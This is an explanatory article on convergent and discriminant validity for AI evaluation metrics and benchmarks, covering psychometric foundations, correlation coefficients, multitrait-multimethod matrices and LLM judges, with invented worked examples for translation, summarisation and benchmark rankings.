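# Convergent validity of evaluation metrics: when agreement between metrics can be relied upon

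## What does it mean for two metrics to measure the same thing?

Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same property agree, especially when they work in different ways. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits such as intelligence or anxiety. Researchers now also apply it to the scores that rank translation systems, text summarisers and other AI models. When two measures with little else in common give similar results, a natural explanation is that both capture the intended property, though other explanations are possible.

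### Constructs, metrics and gold judgements

Suppose a team has built five systems that translate Czech into German and wants to know which translates best. Translation quality is a construct, a property that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), a framework for judging claims about AI, distinguishes constructs from criteria, which one can measure directly. For example, mathematical reasoning is a construct, while accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion.

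The team therefore picks three metrics, which are rules that assign a score to an output or a system. The first is an overlap metric such as chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the translation with those in a professional's reference translation. The second is a learned metric such as COMET, a neural network trained on past human ratings. The third is an LLM judge, a large language model that the team prompts to score each translation from 0 to 100. The team also hires a panel of human raters and uses their assessment as the gold judgement, the standard for checking the three metrics.

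The panel also follows a rule. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe two rating protocols used in the Conference on Machine Translation's (WMT) yearly contest for translation metrics. In Error Span Annotation, raters mark the errors and then set a slider between 0 and 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark and classify the errors, and a formula generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Five minor errors therefore lower the score as much as one major error, a weighting that a reader might well disagree with.

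Any of these scores can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the same object is measured repeatedly. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, has data on both. Ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale, and an automatic judge scored every translation ten times. The standard deviation of the ten scores averaged 15.6 points for the humans and 3.3 for the judge. Yet when the team compared pairs of translations of the same text, the judge favoured the one with the higher gold score in 59.9% of cases. The human average was 54.7%, and guessing would give roughly half.

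The judge was very consistent but only moderately accurate. The consistency comparison favors the judge, because it compares ten people with different opinions with ten runs of one automatic procedure. The accuracy comparison may favor the annotators, because experts produced the gold scores by revising the annotators' scores.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

Translation quality has no fully trusted standard against which the team could check each metric. Human ratings come closest, but they are not very reliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that annotators' agreement on MQM scores for English–German and Chinese–English fell well below 0.667, the usual threshold for even tentative agreement. When a metric disagrees with the human ratings, the ratings may therefore be wrong.

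Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out its logic in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and were concerned with attributes that no available criterion fully defines. One of their examples is a test of "compulsive rigidity" that records whether a patient counts the dots in a figure. A researcher might check the test against a psychiatrist's rating, but if the psychiatrist gave that rating partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, counting dots may be no worse a sample of rigid behaviour. If four such tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, Cronbach and Meehl conclude that all five assess some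 common factor. They see no reason to treat the psychiatrist as the standard until someone has shown that the ratings deserve it.

Their general rule is that two tests of the same construct should normally correlate. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

A new measure can also replace the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. They then found that different observers read it consistently and that its readings followed regular laws, such as a nearly linear relation to the pressure of a gas. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. A translation metric could in principle become a better standard than its human raters in the same way, but showing this would take evidence beyond agreement with the raters,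 as the physical laws provided for the thermometer.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that two procedures measure the same thing when an accepted theory ties both to the same construct, even if nobody has compared them directly. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, though no single procedure measures both. Translation research has no theory of quality that strong, so researchers have to rely mostly on correlations between measures to judge whether they measure the same thing.

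The strength of the evidence from agreement between two metrics depends on how different the metrics are. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed that reliability and validity both require agreement, and placed them on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait through "maximally similar methods", while evidence of validity comes from agreement through "maximally different methods". Running the LLM judge twice with the same prompt is near the reliability end, and comparing the judge with the overlap metric is much further toward validity.

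Real metrics fall along this continuum. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports correlations between metrics over about 14,000 paragraph scores per language pair. For Czech–German, two LLM judges that used the same prompt on different models correlated at 0.73, and two learned metrics from the COMET family, CometKiwi and xCOMET, correlated at 0.71. Correlations between the LLM judges and the COMET metrics were lower, from 0.40 to 0.48. All four are meant to measure translation quality, so at least part of the gap is probably a method effect, which is agreement or disagreement that comes from the way the scores are produced rather than from the construct. The pattern is less tidy in other languages, and for English–Bhojpuri the correlation between xCOMET and the GPT-4.1 judge was practically zero.

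Campbell and Fiske's second requirement was discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure agrees less with measures of other constructs than with other measures of its own. Without it, two measures may correlate highly only because both pick up something broader. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. In the part of his data that they reprint, its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was little sign of a separate social ability. The translation team would have the same worry if its overlap metric correlated as strongly with the length of a translation as with the panel's ratings. Campbell and Fiske's matrix puts all such correlations in one table.

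### Three ways to put a number on agreement

A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement), with 0 meaning no relation of the kind it measures. Three coefficients are in common use, and they can have different values for the same data. Here are invented scores for the team's five systems, all out of 100.

| System | Overlap metric | Learned metric | LLM judge |
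|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 45 | 78 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 76 | 80 |
| D | 55 | 82 | 88 |
| E | 60 | 84 | 92 |

Take the overlap metric and the learned metric first.

**Pearson's correlation** measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. The calculation multiplies each system's distance from the average under one metric by its distance under the other, then adds up the products. The distances are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 for the overlap metric and −8, 0, −2, 4 and 6 for the learned one, so the products add up to 160. Dividing this sum by the combined spread of the two sets of scores removes the units. The squared distances add up to 250 and 120, so the correlation is 160 / √(250 × 120) = 0.92.

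**Spearman's correlation** is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Only B and C swap places, each moving by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. With five systems and no ties, the formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90.

**Kendall's correlation** is calculated from pairs of systems. Five systems make ten pairs. The two metrics put nine pairs in the same order and one, B and C, in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. Many translation researchers now report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the same order, which is 0.90 here. The Kendall and Spearman figures both describe the same single swap, so the lower Kendall figure does not mean weaker agreement.

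The overlap metric and the LLM judge put all five systems in the same order, so their Spearman and Kendall correlations both equal 1. Their Pearson correlation is only 0.88, mainly because the judge gives system A such a low score; without A it would be 0.98. The overlap metric therefore agrees more closely with the learned metric by Pearson, but more closely with the judge by Spearman and Kendall. The coefficients can disagree because, as Lavie and colleagues explain, Pearson takes account of the size of differences but assumes a constant slope and can be distorted by a few outliers, whereas ranking methods ignore size.

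Pearson and Spearman correlations also differ in real data. *VakyArth* (2026), a study of language models in four Indic languages, compared COMET, xCOMET and a third learned metric, MetricX, with human scores for 416 translations. COMET agreed best with the human scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.81 and a Spearman correlation of 0.86, so the two sets of scores matched somewhat better in rank order than in a linear relationship. Each language had a single rater, though, so it is impossible to tell from these data how much of the remaining disagreement came from the rater.

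Two metrics can rank systems identically and still not be interchangeable. Suppose the team releases any system that scores above 75. None of the five would pass on the overlap metric, but three would pass on the LLM judge. The step from A to B is 5 points on one scale and 50 on the other. Even a Pearson correlation of 1 would not solve this, because adding 20 points to every score of one metric leaves all three coefficients unchanged. Correlation can justify swapping one metric for another to rank systems, but setting a release threshold or stating how much better one system is also requires evidence about the scale.

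For example, RankedCOMET, an entry in the WMT25 contest, replaces COMET's scores with values based on their rank within each language pair. Although this changes the numbers, Lavie and colleagues report the same accuracy, 0.539, for both metrics on single translations.

Scales can also shift within one metric. *XQ-MEval* (2026), which built translations of controlled quality in several languages, found that nine metrics were biased across languages, so that averages over languages did not match human judgement. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2025) raises a similar concern about systems. A correlation with human ratings shows that metric scores tend to rise as human scores rise, but not that the metric scores every system on the same scale. A metric can correlate well overall even if it scores one system too high.

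### Agreement about systems and agreement about single translations

So far we have compared scores for whole systems, but two metrics can also agree or disagree about individual outputs. System-level agreement is about which systems are better on average. Item-level agreement, which translation researchers call segment-level, is about which of several translations of the same source is best. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a conference on spoken language translation, evaluates metrics at both levels.

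One can be high while the other is low. Suppose systems D and E translate the same ten sentences, and on each sentence the better translation scores one point higher.

| Sentences | Panel's higher score | Metric's higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | E | D |
| 5–6 | E | E |
| 7–10 | D | E |

According to both the panel and the metric, system E does better on six of the ten sentences and worse on four. The average margin is also the same, so the two agree completely at system level. But they agree on which system did better for only two of the ten sentences, fewer than the five expected from tossing a coin.

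The example is extreme, but the mechanism is common. Averaging cancels errors that sometimes favour one system and sometimes the other, but not errors that always favour the same one. The reverse can therefore also happen, where a metric with a small, consistent bias may score most individual sentences correctly and still rank two closely matched systems in the wrong order.

The two levels also use very different amounts of data. The WMT 2024 datasets that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) analysed contain 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 segments per language pair. A system-level correlation is therefore calculated from about two dozen systems, and it tends to fall when they span a narrow range of quality (range restriction).

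In the 2025 contest, which metric looked better depended on whether the metrics were compared on systems or on single translations. Over 14 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, had an accuracy of 0.849 on systems, ahead of 0.789 for chrF, a far simpler metric. On single translations chrF led, with 0.554 to the judge's 0.489. These accuracies can be compared within each level but not directly across levels, because the two statistics have different floors. A probe that sees only the source text, and so cannot tell two translations of it apart, got 0.509 on systems and 0.193 on single translations.

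That reversal did not appear in the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, which cover eight language directions. There, a judge built on Gemini 3.6 Flash beat chrF both on systems (0.924 to 0.890) and on single translations (0.736 to 0.601). The item-level figures are correlations of score differences, so they are not comparable with the 2025 ones. For the team with five systems, system-level agreement matters for choosing which system to release, and item-level agreement matters for catching individual bad translations.

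## How is agreement between metrics turned into evidence of validity?

One correlation can't separate a shared construct from a method effect. Campbell and Fiske's table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, helps to do so by covering several constructs and several methods at once. ("Trait" is the psychologists' word for a construct.)

Summaries illustrate the matrix better than translations because evaluators commonly score them for several separate qualities, such as coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and factual consistency (whether the source article supports what the summary states).

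### Why one correlation is ambiguous

Suppose two LLM judges score the coherence of the same summaries, and their scores correlate at 0.72. At least two models could explain this.

In the **one-factor model**, each score depends on coherence and on a remainder that the two judges do not share:

score = λ × coherence + remainder

If every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the loading λ is the correlation between a judge's score and coherence. The correlation between the two judges' scores is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.85 each give a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

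The **trait-plus-method model** adds a second common influence, such as a preference for long summaries:

score = λ × coherence + μ × method + remainder

If the method factor is unrelated to coherence, the correlation between the two judges' scores is the product of their coherence loadings plus the product of their method loadings. With all four loadings at 0.6, the correlation is again 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, but coherence accounts for only 36% of the variance in each judge's scores (0.6 squared), compared with 72% in the one-factor model.

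One check is to replace one judge with a metric that works differently. If the judges shared a method factor that the new metric lacks, and the new metric also has a trait loading of 0.6, the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.36. If the judges shared no method factor and the new metric also has a trait loading of 0.85, the correlation stays at 0.72.

However, a fall to 0.36 would not prove that the judges shared a bias, because the new metric may be worse. In the one-factor model, a metric with a loading of 0.42 would also correlate with the remaining judge at about 0.36. Scoring a second construct helps distinguish these explanations, because a bias towards long summaries should also affect the judges' scores for factual consistency, while a poor coherence metric would not.

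### How to read the matrix

In this invented example, human raters, an overlap metric and an LLM judge each score the same summaries for coherence and factual consistency. The overlap metric scores coherence by counting the words that neighbouring sentences share, and consistency by calculating the fraction of the summary's word pairs that also occur in the article.

| | Human coherence | Human consistency | Overlap coherence | Overlap consistency | Judge coherence | Judge consistency |
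|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coherence | (0.70) | | | | | |
| Human consistency | 0.23 | (0.70) | | | | |
| Overlap coherence | 0.44 | 0.13 | (0.90) | | | |
| Overlap consistency | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.19 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge coherence | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.38 | (0.80) | |
| Judge consistency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.75 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Every other number is a correlation, and its meaning depends on what the two scores have in common.

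| Construct | Method | Campbell and Fiske's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | 0.70, human coherence with itself |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | 0.44, human and overlap coherence |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | 0.75, the judge's two scores |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | 0.14, human coherence and overlap consistency |

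Campbell and Fiske read such a table with four criteria:

1. Correlations between different measures of the same construct should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations that either measure has with a different construct measured by the other method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.
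4. The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The overlap metric meets the first three criteria when the team compares it with the human raters. Its scores correlate with theirs at 0.44 for coherence and 0.48 for consistency. Coherence and consistency correlate less with each other, at 0.13 and 0.14 across the two methods, 0.23 within the human ratings and 0.19 within the metric's scores. Testing the fourth criterion requires at least three constructs, because two form only one pair, which leaves no pattern to compare.

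The LLM judge correlates more strongly with the human raters (0.48 for coherence and 0.56 for consistency), so a team that looked only at agreement with humans would choose it. But its coherence score fails the second criterion, because it correlates more strongly with human consistency (0.51) than with human coherence (0.48). Both scores fail the third criterion. They correlate with each other at 0.75, close to their reliability of 0.80, so the judge barely distinguishes the two qualities.

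The overlap metric and the judge also fail the second criterion when compared with each other (0.33 for coherence, against 0.34 and 0.38 for the mismatched pairs). With only those two methods, the team could not have told which one was at fault. The overlap metric passes when compared with the human raters, which suggests that the fault lies with the judge.

A high correlation between a rater's scores for two qualities may come from a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every separate score, but it may also arise because good writers are good at both things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, used a measure of halo intended to exclude real correlations between qualities. On one set of essays the LLM judges' median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and on another it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The figures for the same humans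 changed a great deal with the calibration, so halo figures from different studies are hard to compare. In the invented matrix, the judge's high correlation between the two qualities suggests a halo effect only because the correlation is near 0.2 under both of the other methods.

Real matrices have often been worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 on four traits of schoolchildren, including courtesy and honesty, each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure to meet the third criterion was probably typical of research on individual differences.

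Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods a satisfactory minimum for convergent validity. Evidence for discriminant validity is more limited, because a matrix can only show that a measure differs from the other constructs included in it. The overlap metric could still confuse coherence with fluency, because the example doesn't measure fluency.

In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim compares interpreting such a matrix to a physician reading an X-ray, and thinks this reliance on judgement has put off researchers who want a single coefficient. The matrix is also hard to use because the full design requires every method to measure every construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) therefore adapts some of the matrix's criteria to model rankings on existing benchmarks.

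### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error lowers correlations, so a valid but noisy metric can look worse than a biased but consistent one. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

In rating consistency, the judge and the human raters correlate at 0.56, with reliabilities of 0.80 for the judge and 0.70 for the humans. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.56 / √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.75, which estimates how strongly the two would correlate without random error.

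The judge still fails when the correction is applied to the whole matrix. The correlation between the judge's two scores rises from 0.75 to 0.94, while the correlation between the human raters' two scores rises only from 0.23 to 0.33. In other matrices the correction can change the result, for instance when a metric fails the second or third criterion only because it is noisy.

The corrected figure can still be misleading. A consistent bias counts as reliable, so if the judge and the human raters both favour long summaries, the correction enlarges the part of the correlation that comes from that bias along with the rest. The corrected figure also depends on how the team measures the judge's reliability. Rerunning the same prompt might give a reliability of 0.95 and a corrected correlation of 0.69, while varying the prompt's wording might give a reliability of 0.60 and a corrected correlation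 of 0.86. The second estimate is more relevant if the wording is an arbitrary choice. But neither correction makes the actual judge more accurate, so the uncorrected 0.56 is the better guide when deciding whether to use that judge as it is.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of a reliability coefficient that is unsuitable for measuring a judge's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points, and each point had a gold verdict. Over the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge made errors on 4.72% of the points. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold verdicts, which had no errors by design.

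KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, so it depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread in quality moved the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, with the judge's error rate fixed.

The judge's total scores correlated with the gold totals at 0.921. Putting the two KR-20 values into the correction would give 1.76, which is impossible for a correlation. This happens because the correction assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. KR-20 counts the choice of checklist points as random error, but the judge and the gold verdicts used the same points, so they share much of what KR-20 counts as error.

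### Fitting a factor model

Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. For the three coherence scores in the invented matrix, the one-factor model has an exact solution:

| Coherence score from | Loading |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.80 |
| Overlap metric | 0.55 |
| LLM judge | 0.60 |

The products of these loadings exactly match the three observed correlations, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.33, and the judge looks slightly better than the overlap metric. But three loadings can reproduce nearly any three positive correlations, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. With four scores, the model has to reproduce six correlations from four loadings, so it may not fit.

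The problem appears only when the consistency scores are added. The same calculation for consistency gives loadings of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. The mismatched human and overlap scores then imply that coherence and consistency correlate at about 0.3, since 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.3 is 0.14. On the same assumptions, the judge's coherence score should also correlate with human consistency at 0.14 (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.3), but the correlation in the matrix is 0.51.

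A method factor unique to the judge can't explain this gap, because it would raise the correlation between the judge's own two scores but not their correlations with human scores. More likely, the judge's coherence score partly measures factual consistency. Rewriting the prompt might fix that, but subtracting the judge's average leniency would not.

### What happened with real summarisation metrics

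In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied both the matrix and factor analysis to metrics for generated text. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,700 news summaries from 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and the researchers added 16 types of automatic metric.

They first treated each expert as a method. Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.40 to 0.81 (Kendall's tau). One expert's ratings of different qualities mostly correlated less strongly, except for coherence and relevance, which correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. That is almost as strong as the correlation between different experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81).

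A model with four factors, one for each quality, fitted the experts' ratings well. But the estimated correlation between the coherence and relevance factors was 0.86, so the good fit did not show that the experts had clearly separated those two qualities. Xiao and colleagues warn that metrics trained or validated on such ratings may have the same problem.

They then compared the experts with G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model to score one quality at a time. The part of their matrix for coherence and consistency resembles the invented example:

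| G-Eval score | Expert coherence | Expert consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 |

GPT-3.5's coherence score correlated more strongly with expert ratings of consistency than with expert ratings of coherence. GPT-4 did better, and its coherence and consistency scores both pass the second criterion when only those two qualities are compared. However, its coherence score correlated more strongly with expert ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for each) than with expert ratings of coherence (0.65), and it correlated at 0.90 with GPT-4's own relevance score.

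Some simpler metrics were more selective. SummaQA, which tests whether a question-answering model can answer questions from the summary, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues preferred it as a consistency metric, even though GPT-4's consistency score correlated slightly better with the experts' ratings.

These results are early and rather uncertain. The G-Eval comparison ranks only 17 models, and Kendall's correlation between two unrelated rankings of 17 models has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.62 means little. Comparing whole models may also make the qualities harder to separate, because a better model tends to write summaries that are better in several ways.

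Newer judges may separate the qualities better. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. Average agreement between a judge's scores for different qualities was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, about as low as the experts'. But the judges grouped the qualities differently from the experts, who paired coherence with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43). Alpha also falls when one quality gets higher scores than another, so these figures are not directly comparable with Xiao and colleagues' correlations.

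### A modern version of the criteria

The original criteria require a reader to compare raw correlations by eye, with no allowance for random error. The trait-plus-method model, which seems the natural replacement, is fragile when every trait and method has its own factor. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the software often finds no solution or returns impossible ones, such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit the model. Experts disagree on which simplified version to use instead.

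Marsh and colleagues therefore keep the criteria but apply them to different correlations. They recommend at least three indicators for each combination of construct and method, such as three questions about enjoying mathematics. A factor model uses these indicators to estimate the correlations between the underlying variables, with random error removed. It also gives standard errors, so a researcher can test whether one group of correlations is really higher than another.

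They add a fifth criterion, that the average correlation between constructs should be similar under each method. In the invented matrix, the judge would fail it badly, because its average correlation is 0.75, compared with 0.23 and 0.19 for the other methods.

Their demonstration uses 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. It covers five characteristics, including achievement and self-concept (students' view of their own ability), in mathematics and four sciences, with the school subjects taking the place of methods. Measures of the same characteristic in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. That was 0.28 higher than for different characteristics in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different characteristics in the same subject. The 0.04 difference is small but clearly above zero, with a standard error of about 0.005, though for mathematics it was 0.00.

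Marsh and colleagues also argue that researchers should not automatically treat methods as a nuisance. Achievement scores in the five subjects correlated at 0.68 to 0.82, which is excellent convergence if the goal is to measure general achievement but poor discriminant validity if the goal is to measure biology and chemistry separately. The same ambiguity affects text metrics. If experts and ordinary readers rate summaries differently, the gap may be a method effect, or the two groups may value different things.

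The modern version needs more data than many metric studies have. Marsh and colleagues suggest a minimum sample of more than 200, far above the 17 models in SummEval. SummEval's 1,700 individual summaries would meet that minimum, but they are not independent, because each article has 17 summaries. Using several indicators also doesn't remove a bias that they all share. For example, giving the same judge three rewordings of a coherence prompt would reduce the noise from wording but not the judge's bias toward long summaries.

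### Constructs made of separate parts

Campbell and Fiske recognised that two measures of a trait may fail to correlate because the trait is not a single thing. The main objection to using agreement as a test of validity is based on this possibility.

The factor models above assume that the construct causes the scores. A more coherent summary gets higher scores on every good coherence metric, so those metrics should correlate. Some constructs are instead defined by their parts. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up ratings of 0 to 2 for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The definition doesn't require these ratings to correlate. Dropping skin colour because it correlated poorly with the rest would change what the score covers without making it more valid.

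Overall translation quality arguably combines separate abilities. An MQM score adds up deductions for different kinds of error, and a system may handle technical terms well but grammar badly. A terminology checker and a grammar checker could therefore disagree about most systems even if both worked perfectly.

A good metric can correlate weakly even with the total quality score. Suppose that score is the sum of five uncorrelated parts with equal variance. A perfect measure of one part would correlate with the total at only 1/√5, or about 0.45, and would have zero correlation with a perfect measure of any other part.

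How far to take this argument is controversial. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) argues that some indicators affect the construct instead of depending on it, but calls itself a "minority report". It also notes that such indicators would have serious implications for factor analysis and reliability theory, since most measurement methods assume that the construct affects the indicators.

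The objection accounts for disagreement between the parts of a composite, but not between two measures of the whole. Two nurses who work out the Apgar score of the same baby should get similar totals. Two metrics for overall translation quality should also agree if they give the parts similar weights. If one metric weights two uncorrelated parts equally and another weights them three to one, their totals correlate at 0.89 even with no measurement error.

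The objection that a construct has several parts can also become an excuse for any failed comparison, because a researcher can always raise it afterwards. Correlations alone can't show whether two scores measure the same thing, since different parts of a composite may happen to correlate. A team should therefore state in advance which scores are supposed to measure the same thing. In SummEval, coherence and factual consistency are plausible parts of overall summary quality, so a low correlation between them is not a defect, but three experts who all rate coherence should agree.

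## Do AI benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree?

A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a metric, such as 1,000 school mathematics problems scored by the share of correct answers. It is usually presented as a measure of a construct, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If benchmarks measure the constructs they are meant to, two reasoning benchmarks should rank AI models in a similar order, and a bias benchmark should rank them differently.

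In the broadest comparison so far, reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Benchmarks for several kinds of safety often did not agree at all.

### How often benchmark authors check

Most benchmark papers do not test whether their scores agree with other measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, but an argument alone could count as evidence, such as that the tasks came from real programming work. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others for a similar construct, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

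These percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to use judgement. On 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the review, 43% of the papers reused data from existing benchmarks, so some benchmarks may agree partly because they share questions.

### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, on which the researchers ran 53 models from 31 families. Benchmark papers describe their constructs in many different ways, so the researchers gave each benchmark one of 11 labels. Four are capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other seven are refusal (declining harmful requests), over-refusal (declining harmless ones), safety detection (recognising harmful text), ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour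 and bias.

They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. On the other four, scores depended too much on answer format. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, specified a single-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed a two-word route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

The researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between the model rankings from each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They then averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

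Correlations between benchmarks with the same label averaged 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. For refusal, safety detection and bias, they varied widely and were often near or below zero. Among the capabilities, only summarisation was distinct from the others. Without it, pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than pairs with different labels (the difference was 0.00), so the remaining benchmarks show convergent but not discriminant validity.

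These results also hold for newer models. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later.

### One shared ability or two?

A ranking reduces each model's performance on a benchmark to one number. The researchers therefore also examined individual answers on 37 benchmarks that mark each answer as right or wrong. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

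P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted two versions of this formula, one with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and used both versions to predict them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the second ability hardly raises the AUC, one ability describes the pair about as well as two.

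| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same label, all capabilities | 0.012 |
| Same label, all safety constructs | 0.032 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Adding a second ability helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. Like the rankings, this result gave no sign of two separate abilities.

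Refusal and over-refusal scores may both reflect a single trait, caution, even though they look like the clearest case of two different constructs in the table. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at accepting harmless ones (average correlation −0.42), and caution could produce that pattern by raising one score and lowering the other. The one-ability formula can't represent this, because a higher θ always improves both scores. The researchers reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid the same problem with capability benchmarks, but they describe no such step for refusal. The 0.062 therefore shows that the two scores are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they measure two separate traits.

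### Why a high correlation is cheap evidence

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may agree because larger models do better at almost everything. Psychologists use the term "general factor" for an influence that raises nearly all test scores together. Because of such a factor, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a history quiz could correlate highly even though they test different subjects.

| Model | Size | Mathematics | History |
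|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 35 | 35 |
| B | Small | 35 | 45 |
| C | Small | 45 | 35 |
| D | Small | 45 | 45 |
| E | Large | 55 | 55 |
| F | Large | 55 | 65 |
| G | Large | 65 | 55 |
| H | Large | 65 | 65 |

The average score on both benchmarks is 50. The products of each model's two distances from the average add up to 800, and the squared distances add up to 1,000 for each benchmark, so Pearson's correlation is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80. But among the four small models the correlation is zero, because those that score 45 in mathematics do no better in history than those that score 35. It is also zero among the four large models. Each benchmark correlates with size at 0.894, and 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.80, so size accounts for the whole correlation between the benchmarks.

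If two mathematics benchmarks also correlated at 0.80 across these models, that would be little evidence that they measure a distinct mathematical ability. The evidence would be better if they still correlated among models of the same size, while a mathematics benchmark and a history benchmark did not.

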